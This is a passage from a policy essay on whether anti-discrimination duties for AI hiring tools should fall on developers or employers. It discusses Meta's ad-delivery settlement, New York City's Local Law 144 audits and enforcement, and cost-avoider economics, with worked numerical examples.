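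Outsiders may eventually be able to do part of this work. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe a way to estimate whether a large model has a less discriminatory alternative by training as few as seven small models and extrapolating. They tested it on synthetic data. The claimant would still need the other side to provide a sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair. Failing to reject that hypothesis on limited data would not prove it true. Even if these methods work well, they can only indicate that a better model exists, and someone with control over the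 product would still have to build it.

### Legal fears and business vetoes

Reducing a disparity requires attention to race or sex, which might itself be disparate treatment. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* traces this worry to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. A city threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam after white candidates qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Court ruled for the firefighters who sued, holding that before an employer throws out such results, it needs a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidance will probably make companies even more worried.

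Black and colleagues respond that courts have long allowed employers to look for sources of bias in their own procedures and remove them. Their proposed search would use demographic data only to test finished candidate models, not to train them. The timing also differs, because the firefighters had already taken the exam, whereas a developer choosing between models before release takes no result away from anybody. But no court had ruled on a duty to search when the article appeared, and a developer cannot be sure that a judge would accept the distinction.

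Lenders have faced this uncertainty for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how American lenders look for discrimination. Most who described a search for a less discriminatory model said they removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. A few lenders instead generated thousands of candidate models and, from those performing within 1% or 2% of the best, chose the one with the least disparity.

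Many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, for fear of disparate treatment. One engineer said the team would hear that a model had failed its disparity test and needed changing, but could not see the results and so did not know what to change. Executives could also overrule the fair-lending team if they thought an alternative cost too much. Another interviewee described modellers who objected to a loss of one millionth on a standard measure of performance.

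The interviews suggest that companies with control over a model do not necessarily use that control to reduce discrimination. Participants said that examinations by regulators, more than the risk of lawsuits, led lenders to search for less discriminatory models. Yet fair-lending law does not cover the companies that sell credit scores to lenders, so a company may control a widely used score without any duty to look for a less discriminatory one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the law, has since removed disparate-impact liability from its main regulation on equal credit, but the statute is unchanged, and courts have consistently read it as prohibiting disparate impact.

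### The Meta housing-advertising settlement

The settlement between the federal government and Meta addressed a problem that only Meta could fix. An advertiser on Facebook chose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then selected which of those users saw the advertisement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the users who saw housing advertisements differed by sex and estimated race from those eligible to see them. An advertiser could target everyone in a city and still reach mostly white users, and it had no access to the algorithms responsible.

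The second algorithm that Meta had agreed to add, the Variance Reduction System, brought the actual audience closer to the eligible one. If half the eligible users are women but women account for 42% of the times the advertisement appears, the variance is 8%. The settlement required a rising share of housing advertisements to stay below a variance of 10%, and a smaller share below 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results, and one of its reports gives these figures for advertisements shown at least 300 times.

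| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Share of advertisements required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% |

Guidehouse also found that Meta complied from January to April 2024 and from May to August. The margin was sometimes narrow. For one period beginning in September, Guidehouse reported that 81.3% of advertisements stayed within the 10% limit for race, while the settlement required 80.1%. Nearly one advertisement in five could exceed the limit without breaching the settlement. According to a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court, the agreement was to run until 27 June 2026.

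Meta could meet the settlement's targets without showing housing advertisements to more people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the settlement counts how often an advertisement appears, not how many different people see it. Meta could also comply by showing the advertisement less to the favoured group. In experiments with real advertisements, Meta's system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers' own method reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that the drawback came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

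The case is strong evidence that the owner of an algorithm can change its results for every customer at once, but weaker evidence about software that a developer sells and someone else runs. Meta ran the advertising system itself, so it saw every result and could adjust delivery continuously. A vendor that hosts its hiring tool online is in a similar position with regard to the tool's scores, unlike one that installs software on an employer's computers.

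### When many employers use the same model

A developer's control matters more when the developer has many customers. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same model, or with models that share important components. These organisations may all reject an applicant whom the model misjudges.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same score and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer is just as accurate in the second case, and none can see that the others have rejected the same person.

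Experiments suggest that sharing components makes systems more likely to fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same individuals more often than chance would predict. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit by race or sex could miss it. In 2023, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested commercial text, image and speech systems on 11 datasets and found some people whose data every available system got wrong. Improving an individual system rarely reduced the number of such cases. Neither study covered hiring software, and employers that share a tool may still set different cut-offs, and their recruiters may act differently on the results.

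Model multiplicity offers a possible remedy. The developer could give different employers different models of equal accuracy, so that an applicant whom one model misjudges has a chance with another. Individual employers could not coordinate this among themselves. But the developer would have more models to test and would need to explain to its customers why the same résumé receives different scores.

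### Bias that comes from combining components

So far the developer has been a company with one model. The résumé parser that Sharma and Molamohammadi describe contributes to discrimination only in combination with other components, such as a ranker that scores the extracted facts and a threshold below which the employer rejects applicants. An invented example shows how this could happen:

1. The parser misses one job on 30% of men's résumés and 30% of women's. Its error rate is equal, so it passes. But on the women's résumés it always misses the latest job, perhaps because it misreads dates after a career break. It misses the latest job of only 5% of men, and an earlier job of the other 25%.
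2. The ranker gives equally qualified men and women equal scores when the extracted facts are correct, so it passes too. It takes 15 points off if the latest job is missing.
3. The employer interviews applicants who score above 80. With correct facts, 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would score between 81 and 95, and nobody would score higher. Equal numbers pass.

When the employer combines the parts, 5% of those 40 men and 30% of those 40 women fall below the threshold. That leaves 38 men and 28 women, an impact ratio of 0.74.

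The parser's developer could correct how it reads dates, the ranker's developer could stop treating a missing job entry as time without a job, and the employer could have someone read the résumés with gaps. But none of them would have a reason to act based on its own test. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that New York's audit law is unclear about what counts as "the automated tool" when a system has several components, and that annual audits rely on the system staying the same, although parsers, rankers and thresholds keep changing.

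The example weakens the premise only for some products. If one company selects the parser and the ranker and sells them as a package, it controls how they interact and can test them together at a range of thresholds. If the employer buys the parts separately and connects them itself, no vendor controls the combination, and the employer is acting as a developer even if it has never trained a model.

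### Code, data and design

Whether a developer has control also depends on how the discrimination arose. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2026), Edwin Eboigbe separates three causes and matches each with a legal theory. The examples and the last column below apply his scheme to the résumé tool.

| Cause | Example | Legal theory | Who usually controls it |
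|---|---|---|---|
| Code: someone deliberately wrote a discriminatory rule | The tool rejects everyone over 55 | Disparate treatment | Whoever wrote the rule, possibly the employer |
| Data: the system absorbed a pattern from skewed records | The model imitates past recruiters who preferred men | Disparate impact | The developer, unless it trained the model on that employer's own records |
| Design: nobody tested a choice for its discriminatory potential | The model predicts supervisors' ratings, which no one compared by group | A duty to investigate, which is still underdeveloped | The developer |

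Eboigbe warns that a good defence against one kind of claim may be useless or even harmful against another. A developer accused of writing a discriminatory rule could answer that the model learned the pattern from data without anyone intending it. A developer who gave that answer in a disparate impact case would concede much of what the plaintiff needs to show.

Developers most clearly control a system's design. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm, for example, chose cost as the outcome to predict, and the hospitals could not change it. Developers' control over data depends on whose records they use. If a vendor trains a separate model on each employer's past hires, the employer supplied the bias, but the vendor still chose to use those records and could have tested the result. For code, who developed the product may not matter, because many products let customers write their own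 rules.

### Who the developer is when one model runs on another

Many newer hiring tools run on a general-purpose language model from another company. The tool's maker writes instructions for the model, sends it résumés and turns its answers into scores. Each company could claim, with some justification, that the other is the developer.

Such arrangements are common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used public documents about relationships between AI companies to identify about 9,700 organisations. A company was often a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another. The map leaves out private deals and does not measure discrimination, but it shows why a law written for one developer and one deployer will often fit these relationships badly.

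The two companies control different things. The company that trained the general-purpose model chose its data and shaped its behaviour, so it influences any associations the model makes between names, sexes and occupations. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite several studies that found racial and gender associations in language models used to screen résumés. The hiring-tool company, an integrator, decided to use the model for hiring. It also decides what the model sees, whether names are removed, what counts as a good answer and how answers become scores.

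For discrimination in hiring, the integrator is therefore the more natural company to treat as the developer. It is the first company in the chain whose product has a definite purpose, so it is the first that can compare selection rates for that purpose. It can also search for less discriminatory versions without training a model, by trying other instructions or another company's model. The original developer has less reason to test for one use among thousands, but only it can change the underlying model. If competing integrators all build on that model, its faults can cause all their products to reject the same applicants.

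The integrator's control can also be temporary, because an update to the hosted model could bring back a disparity the integrator had removed. To keep control, the integrator would need a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice of changes, and would have to repeat its tests after each update.

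## Do deployers know the context that decides the outcome?

Two employers can buy the same résumé tool and get different results by race or sex, because each has its own applicants, cut-off score and recruiters. Supporters of the deployer-first position think these differences matter more than anything the developer does. If they are right, the third premise of the developer-first argument is false. That premise holds that what only the deployer knows or decides does not usually change the outcome enough to outweigh the developer's information and control.

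### The case for regulating deployers

An employer that uses the résumé tool knows several things that the developer usually does not:

- Who applies. The employer decides where to advertise a job, which affects how many women or older people apply and what experience they have.
- Where the cut-off lies, and whether it moves when a vacancy is hard to fill.
- What staff do with the score. Recruiters might read every application and merely glance at the score, or never open an application below the cut-off.
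- Who complains. A rejected applicant writes to the employer and may not know that another company built the software.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that regulators should oversee deployers instead of developers, because deployers, which it calls "operators", "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) quotes the comment but does not adopt its conclusion. NTIA accepts that nobody can identify every risk before deployment, and that deployers may modify a system or use it in ways its developer never intended. But it finds good reasons to hold developers accountable too, since they make critical early decisions and have knowledge that others lack.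 It wants developers to tell deployers how a system is meant to be used, and deployers to report back on its actual effects.

BSA, the trade association whose June 2026 paper defends the shared position, adds a comparison with privacy law. Many privacy statutes distinguish a "controller", which decides how and why to process personal data, from a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions. An employer using a hiring tool resembles the controller because it decides what the tool is for. The comparison is weaker for the tool's design, because a payroll company processes data as the employer asks, whereas the résumé tool's developer decides for itself what makes a good applicant.

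An employer that receives no complaints from applicants has also learned little about whether its tool discriminates. Applicants whom an algorithm rejects often get a form letter or no answer, and they can't tell whether other applicants did better. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann makes this point about applicants in New York City, which had received no complaints under its hiring-algorithm law more than a year after the law took effect.

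The employer's knowledge of its applicants and cut-off is much more useful, because a change in either can alter the impact ratio even if the model stays the same.

### Testing in the lab and in the field

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described several mistakes computer scientists make when trying to build fair systems. One is the "portability trap", the failure to see that an algorithm designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers leave out local details so that others can reuse their code anywhere, but Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness often depends on those details.

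A developer can fall into this trap even if it has tested its product conscientiously. Suppose the résumé tool selects 60% of applicants with at least five years' experience and 20% of those with less, regardless of sex. The developer tests it on a sample in which half the men and half the women have that much experience. An employer then uses it in an occupation that women have only recently begun to enter.

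| Applicants | Share with five years' experience | Selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's sample: men | 50% | 40% | |
| Developer's sample: women | 50% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Employer's applicants: men | 75% | 50% | |
| Employer's applicants: women | 25% | 30% | 0.60 |

The developer measured a perfect ratio, but the employer, using the same model and cut-off, gets one well below the four-fifths threshold. Sharma and Molamohammadi mention the same difficulty with EU law, which calls for developers to use representative data even though a system trained on one company's records may be biased when applied to another company's applicants.

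This distinction is usually described as testing "in the lab", which uses the developer's own pooled data before sale, and testing "in the field", which uses one deployer's data under real conditions. Razis, who takes these terms from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, argues in *Deployers and developers* that neither test can replace the other, and that a developer with hundreds or thousands of customers cannot reproduce all their circumstances. He cites a settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission required a deployer to test AI tools under conditions that closely matched their actual use. He also warns that if the law lets deployers rely on a developer's assessment, they may believe that somebody has dealt with risks that nobody has examined.

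Razis managed public policy for Workday, a company that sells hiring software and benefits when its customers share the work of testing. His point about field tests still holds, but the example above shows how a developer can make a lab test more useful to employers with different applicants. If the developer reports that the tool selects 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of others, an employer that knows its applicants' experience can calculate the ratio of 0.60 before using the tool. This works only for characteristics that somebody has recorded. If the tool also responds to regional differences in writing style, for example, and nobody has measured them, only a field test will reveal the disparity.

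Field tests, though, usually come after real applicants have been rejected. An employer can partly avoid this by scoring applicants for some months without showing recruiters the scores. But a small employer could wait years before it had enough applicants to tell a disparity from chance.

### One model at three cut-offs

An employer can also change the impact ratio just by moving the cut-off. Suppose the résumé tool's scores are normally distributed (the familiar bell curve) in two groups, each with a standard deviation of 1. Group A's average score is 0, and group B's is 0.3 lower. The share of each group selected is the part of its curve above the cut-off. For a cut-off *c* and a gap *d* between the averages, the impact ratio is

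(1 − Φ(*c* + *d*)) / (1 − Φ(*c*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Three employers that choose cut-offs of −1, 0 and 1.5 get these results.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.54 |

The first employer passes the four-fifths rule, the second narrowly fails it and the third falls far below it, although all three use the same model and have the same kind of applicants. The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so a small gap between the two groups' curves makes a large proportional difference to how many people in each group score above a high cut-off. With this model, an employer passes only if it selects at least about 60% of group A.

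Those who would put the duties on deployers would say that the employer therefore decides whether the tool has a disparate impact, and that a developer can't certify a model as fair when its fairness depends on a number the employer will choose. There is a good reply. Suppose the developer finds a less discriminatory version of the model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
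|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 81.6% | 0.97 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 5.5% | 0.82 |

All three employers now pass. The developer has done with one change what each employer would otherwise have had to do separately, and not all of them could have done it. If 500 people from each group apply, about 800 get an interview with a cut-off of −1, 441 with a cut-off of 0 and 51 with a cut-off of 1.5. An employer with two vacancies can't sensibly interview 800 people. The cut-off is legally the employer's choice, but the numbers of applicants and vacancies largely determine it. Employers with many applicants per job are also the most likely to buy a screening tool, so high cut-offs are probably common.

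The reply has limits. Even with the smaller gap, the ratio falls below 0.80 if the employer selects fewer than about 4% of group A. A developer may also be unable to shrink the gap that far without losing accuracy. And the gap depends partly on who applies, so a developer that has reduced it to 0.1 in its own sample may have a customer at which it is still 0.3, because of the portability trap.

The example therefore supports the third premise for only some products and employers. If the gap is small across applicant pools, the employer has little to get wrong. If the gap is moderate, whether the employer passes depends on the cut-off. In both cases, a developer can calculate the ratio at every cut-off from its own data and give the employer the results, so the employer knows roughly what a higher cut-off will do. The employer would then have to check the figures against its own applicants.

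### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is a version of the deployer-first position. It puts duties on employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools, and none on the companies that build them. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. They explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere, and that employment discrimination law already concentrates on the employer's decision. Employers' location may therefore have mattered as much as their knowledge in New York's decision to regulate them.

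The law covers an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test only if the employer does one of the following:

1. relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone;
2. gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or
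3. uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three main duties for an employer that uses such a tool. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. It must post a summary of the latest audit conspicuously on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The employer does not have to grant an alternative unless another law requires it, as disability law sometimes does.

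If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio from the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score in the sample.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although it could still be sued under ordinary discrimination law. Applicants have no right to sue for breaches of the audit and notice rules. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces those rules and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

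### The search for published audits

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues organised 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices the way a job-seeker would. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus large internship providers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

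| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without vacancies there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The true rate among New York employers may have been lower than 5%, because the researchers had added some employers whose audits they already knew about. But they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, and the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

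The study does not establish whether the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool. It might use one but have decided that the law does not apply because recruiters give the score no more weight than other criteria. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have completed an audit and kept the results private. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these is true, so the public cannot determine whether the employer is complying, a state Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

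Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York City. Because the law's scope depends on how much weight an employer gives a score, two employers can use the same model and only one of them will need an audit. Someone who applied to both would have the law's protection with only one.

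One reason given for placing the duty on deployers first is that an employer knows how its staff use a score. In New York, that same knowledge lets the employer decide whether it has a duty at all, and outsiders cannot easily check its decision.

Even employers that complied did little to help applicants. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The audits consisted mostly of tables with little explanation, and gave applicants no information about how fairly the employer's human recruiters would have treated them.

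The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports, with surprisingly good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers published favourable audits and withheld others. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that contained ratios below 0.80, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

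An employer could rationally withhold an unfavourable audit. The highest penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and an employer could reasonably have doubted that the city would impose it. If the employer published a ratio of 0.60, a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use it as evidence in a discrimination case worth much more. Federal agencies have since lost interest in disparate impact, but private plaintiffs can still use such evidence.

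### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some software vendors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage job applications.

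In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the Cornell result than it appears to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Many of the audits revealed little about the employer that posted them, which is the more serious problem for the deployer-first position. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer in question. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a video-interview company, and these audits seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use "test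 data" instead, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treated anybody.

Audits of scoring tools also leave out the employer's cut-off, because the law requires auditors to use the median score. On the normal curves from the earlier example, with two groups of equal size and a gap of 0.2, about 54% of group A and 46% of group B score above the combined median. The impact ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths threshold. But an employer with a cut-off of 1.5 selects 6.7% of group A and 4.5% of group B, for a ratio of 0.67, well below the threshold. That employer can publish the 0.85 and still fully comply with the law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and use the thresholds that employers apply.

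Missing answers made the results still harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these applicants could shift each ratio. Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to be women and 50% of the men, so the reported ratio is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The ratio would be 0.53 if all 50 were women the tool rejected (40 of 150 women selected, or 27%), and 1.20 if all were women it selected (90 of 150, or 60%).

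In the audits that reported how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which is still a large proportion of ratios that an auditor could not be sure were above the threshold.

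Some of the missing information was basic, and the employer should have had it. The researchers could not identify the job or position in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. They could find a 2024 follow-up to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, despite the requirement for an annual audit.

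### Enforcement up to late 2026

For its first two years, the law depended mainly on complaints from people who often didn't know it applied to them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

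The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own written investigation procedure or consulted the city's technology office. Companies that had published no audits were harder to investigate, and the department rarely looked for them.

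Accounts differ on whether the law let the department investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that it did not. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have done more without changing the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources for a more active approach. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools during investigations and better handling of complaints. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to study why complaints were so few. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI had produced about a fifth of the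 reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined.

The city's approach has since changed. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from 17 November, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

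The City Council held a hearing in October 2026 on a package of AI bills. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the bills defined terms such as "AI provider" too broadly, so at least part of the package seems to be aimed at suppliers as well as users. It is unclear whether any of the bills would amend Local Law 144, or whether the city has ever fined an employer under that law.

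### How much of the failure comes from choosing employers

Local Law 144 has plainly disappointed its supporters. That does not prove that duties on deployers do not work, though a developer-first advocate might argue it does. The city made several questionable choices at once, and no comparable city put the same duties on developers, so the only way to judge how much each choice contributed to the failure is to look at how the problems arose.

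The shortage of published audits is mostly due to how the law defines the tools it covers. NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reports that an earlier draft of the rules would have required audits of most automated hiring tools. In it, Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the Cornell study, says the final version gave employers "almost unlimited discretion" over whether it applied to them. Wright and colleagues would instead have the law cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The city could adopt that definition and still leave the duties on employers. A law for developers would probably have used such a definition from the start, though, since a developer knows what its product is for and can't claim exemption because of how a customer's recruiters behave.

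What the audits contain also depends on how the law is drafted. The best reason for putting the duty on employers is that they know their applicants and their cut-offs, yet New York's law lets them publish an audit based on other companies' applicants and a cut-off that nobody uses. The developer could have run such an audit, which is close to a lab test, once for all its customers. A law that required each employer to report its own selection rates at its own cut-off would be a much better test of the deployer-first position.

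Other problems do come from placing the duty on employers. An employer generally can't give its auditor access to a vendor's model or training data, and the law does not oblige the vendor to help. A perfect definition and an energetic regulator would not change this. Employers also have more reason to fear publishing damaging evidence, because federal employment law makes them the natural defendants in a discrimination case. A developer that published the same ratio would risk losing customers, but rejected applicants would find it harder to sue. Of the 19 audit reports that Wright and colleagues found within a month of the law taking effect, five came from vendors, which had no duty to publish them.

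The number of companies to supervise also affects enforcement. Sharma and Molamohammadi put the number of commercial AI tools for human resources at over 250. An agency could plausibly keep track of that many products, but New York has many thousands of employers, any of which might be using one. The department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, so it would probably have supervised developers badly too. But it would have had fewer companies to find and would not have needed applicants to find them.

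The city's new approach may help to separate these causes, because it strengthens enforcement but has so far kept the same definition and left the duty on employers. If employers respond by publishing many more audits, weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. If most instead reply that the law does not apply to them, as 23 of 26 told the researchers, the city will need a different definition before it can learn much about whether employers were the right ones to bear the duty.

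## Should the duty go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply?

New York City regulated employers partly because it could not reach developers based elsewhere. A national legislature can choose between the two, and the developer-first argument assumes that it should assign compliance duties to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Unlike the argument's other premises, this one is about what the law ought to require.

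### The cheapest cost avoider

The principle comes from the economic analysis of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. Suppose sparks from a train set fire to a farmer's crops. The railway could prevent the fire with a $200 spark guard, and the farmer could prevent it with a $5,000 firebreak. The railway is the "cheapest cost avoider". If it has to pay for burnt crops, it will fit the guard. Under this principle, the railway should be liable even if it did nothing wrong in the ordinary sense.

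Calabresi was writing about liability, but the developer-first argument applies his idea to compliance duties. A liable company can decide for itself how much care is worth taking, whereas under a compliance duty the legislature has to decide, and it may require tests that cost more than the harm they prevent. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that rules set in advance still have an advantage when victims are unlikely to sue, when companies could not afford to pay for the harm they cause, and when regulators understand the risk at least as well as the companies do. The first condition holds for hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue. It is much less clear that regulators understand the models as well as developers do.

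Legislators may also not know which company can prevent discrimination most cheaply. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that the cost should then go to whoever could most easily get the other party to act if the choice proved wrong. This favours putting the duty on the developer. A developer with 400 customers already has a contract with each of them and can require them all to monitor their results. An employer that wants a better model has to persuade the developer to build it, and would probably prefer that the other 399 customers pay for it.

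### When both companies need to take care

The idea of the cheapest cost avoider is useful when one party's precautions are enough. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes accidents that only the injurer can prevent from those that the victim can also help prevent. A homeowner can do nothing about a plane that crashes into the house, but a cyclist and a driver can each make a collision less likely. If the driver always pays in full, the cyclist has less reason to be careful.

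Applicants can do little to prevent software from discriminating against them, but care by either the developer or the deployer may reduce the harm. Suppose a developer sells a résumé-screening tool to 400 employers. The developer can search for a less discriminatory version and test it, for a one-time cost of $500,000. Each employer can check selection rates at its own cut-off and correct problems, at a cost of $5,000. Expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its probability.

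| Who takes care | Expected harm per customer | Harm across 400 customers | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30,000 | $12.0m | $0 | $12.0m |
| Developer only | $12,000 | $4.8m | $0.5m | $5.3m |
| Deployers only | $20,000 | $8.0m | $2.0m | $10.0m |
| Both | $2,000 | $0.8m | $2.5m | $3.3m |

If only one side could have a legal duty, it should be the developer, because the total would be $5.3 million instead of $10 million. But the total is lowest when both act. Relying on the developer alone would waste $2 million, because each employer would skip a $5,000 check that prevents $10,000 of harm.

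The example also makes it harder to say who has the "main" duty. Developer care prevents $18,000 of harm per customer, compared with $10,000 for employer care. But when both take care, the employers spend $2 million in total and the developer spends $500,000. Anyone who says the developer should have the main duty must therefore mean the duty that prevents the most harm, not the one that costs the most to carry out.

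The cheapest arrangement depends on how many customers the developer has. With one customer, the total cost, including any remaining harm, would be $25,000 with deployer care alone, $30,000 with no care, $507,000 with care by both, and $512,000 with developer care alone. Each additional customer adds $18,000 to the benefit of developer care, which costs $500,000. If the employers are already taking care, the benefit is $486,000 with 27 customers and $504,000 with 28, so developer care is worth its cost once there are at least 28 customers.

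Different figures can make the employer's check unnecessary. If developer care reduced the harm to $4,000 per customer, and an employer's check could remove only $3,000 of that, the check would not be worth its $5,000 cost. This might be true of a tool whose scores differ very little between groups, whoever applies. The money and time required also vary widely in practice. Each of Hays and colleagues' small models cost a fraction of a cent, while the Upstart search took almost two years.

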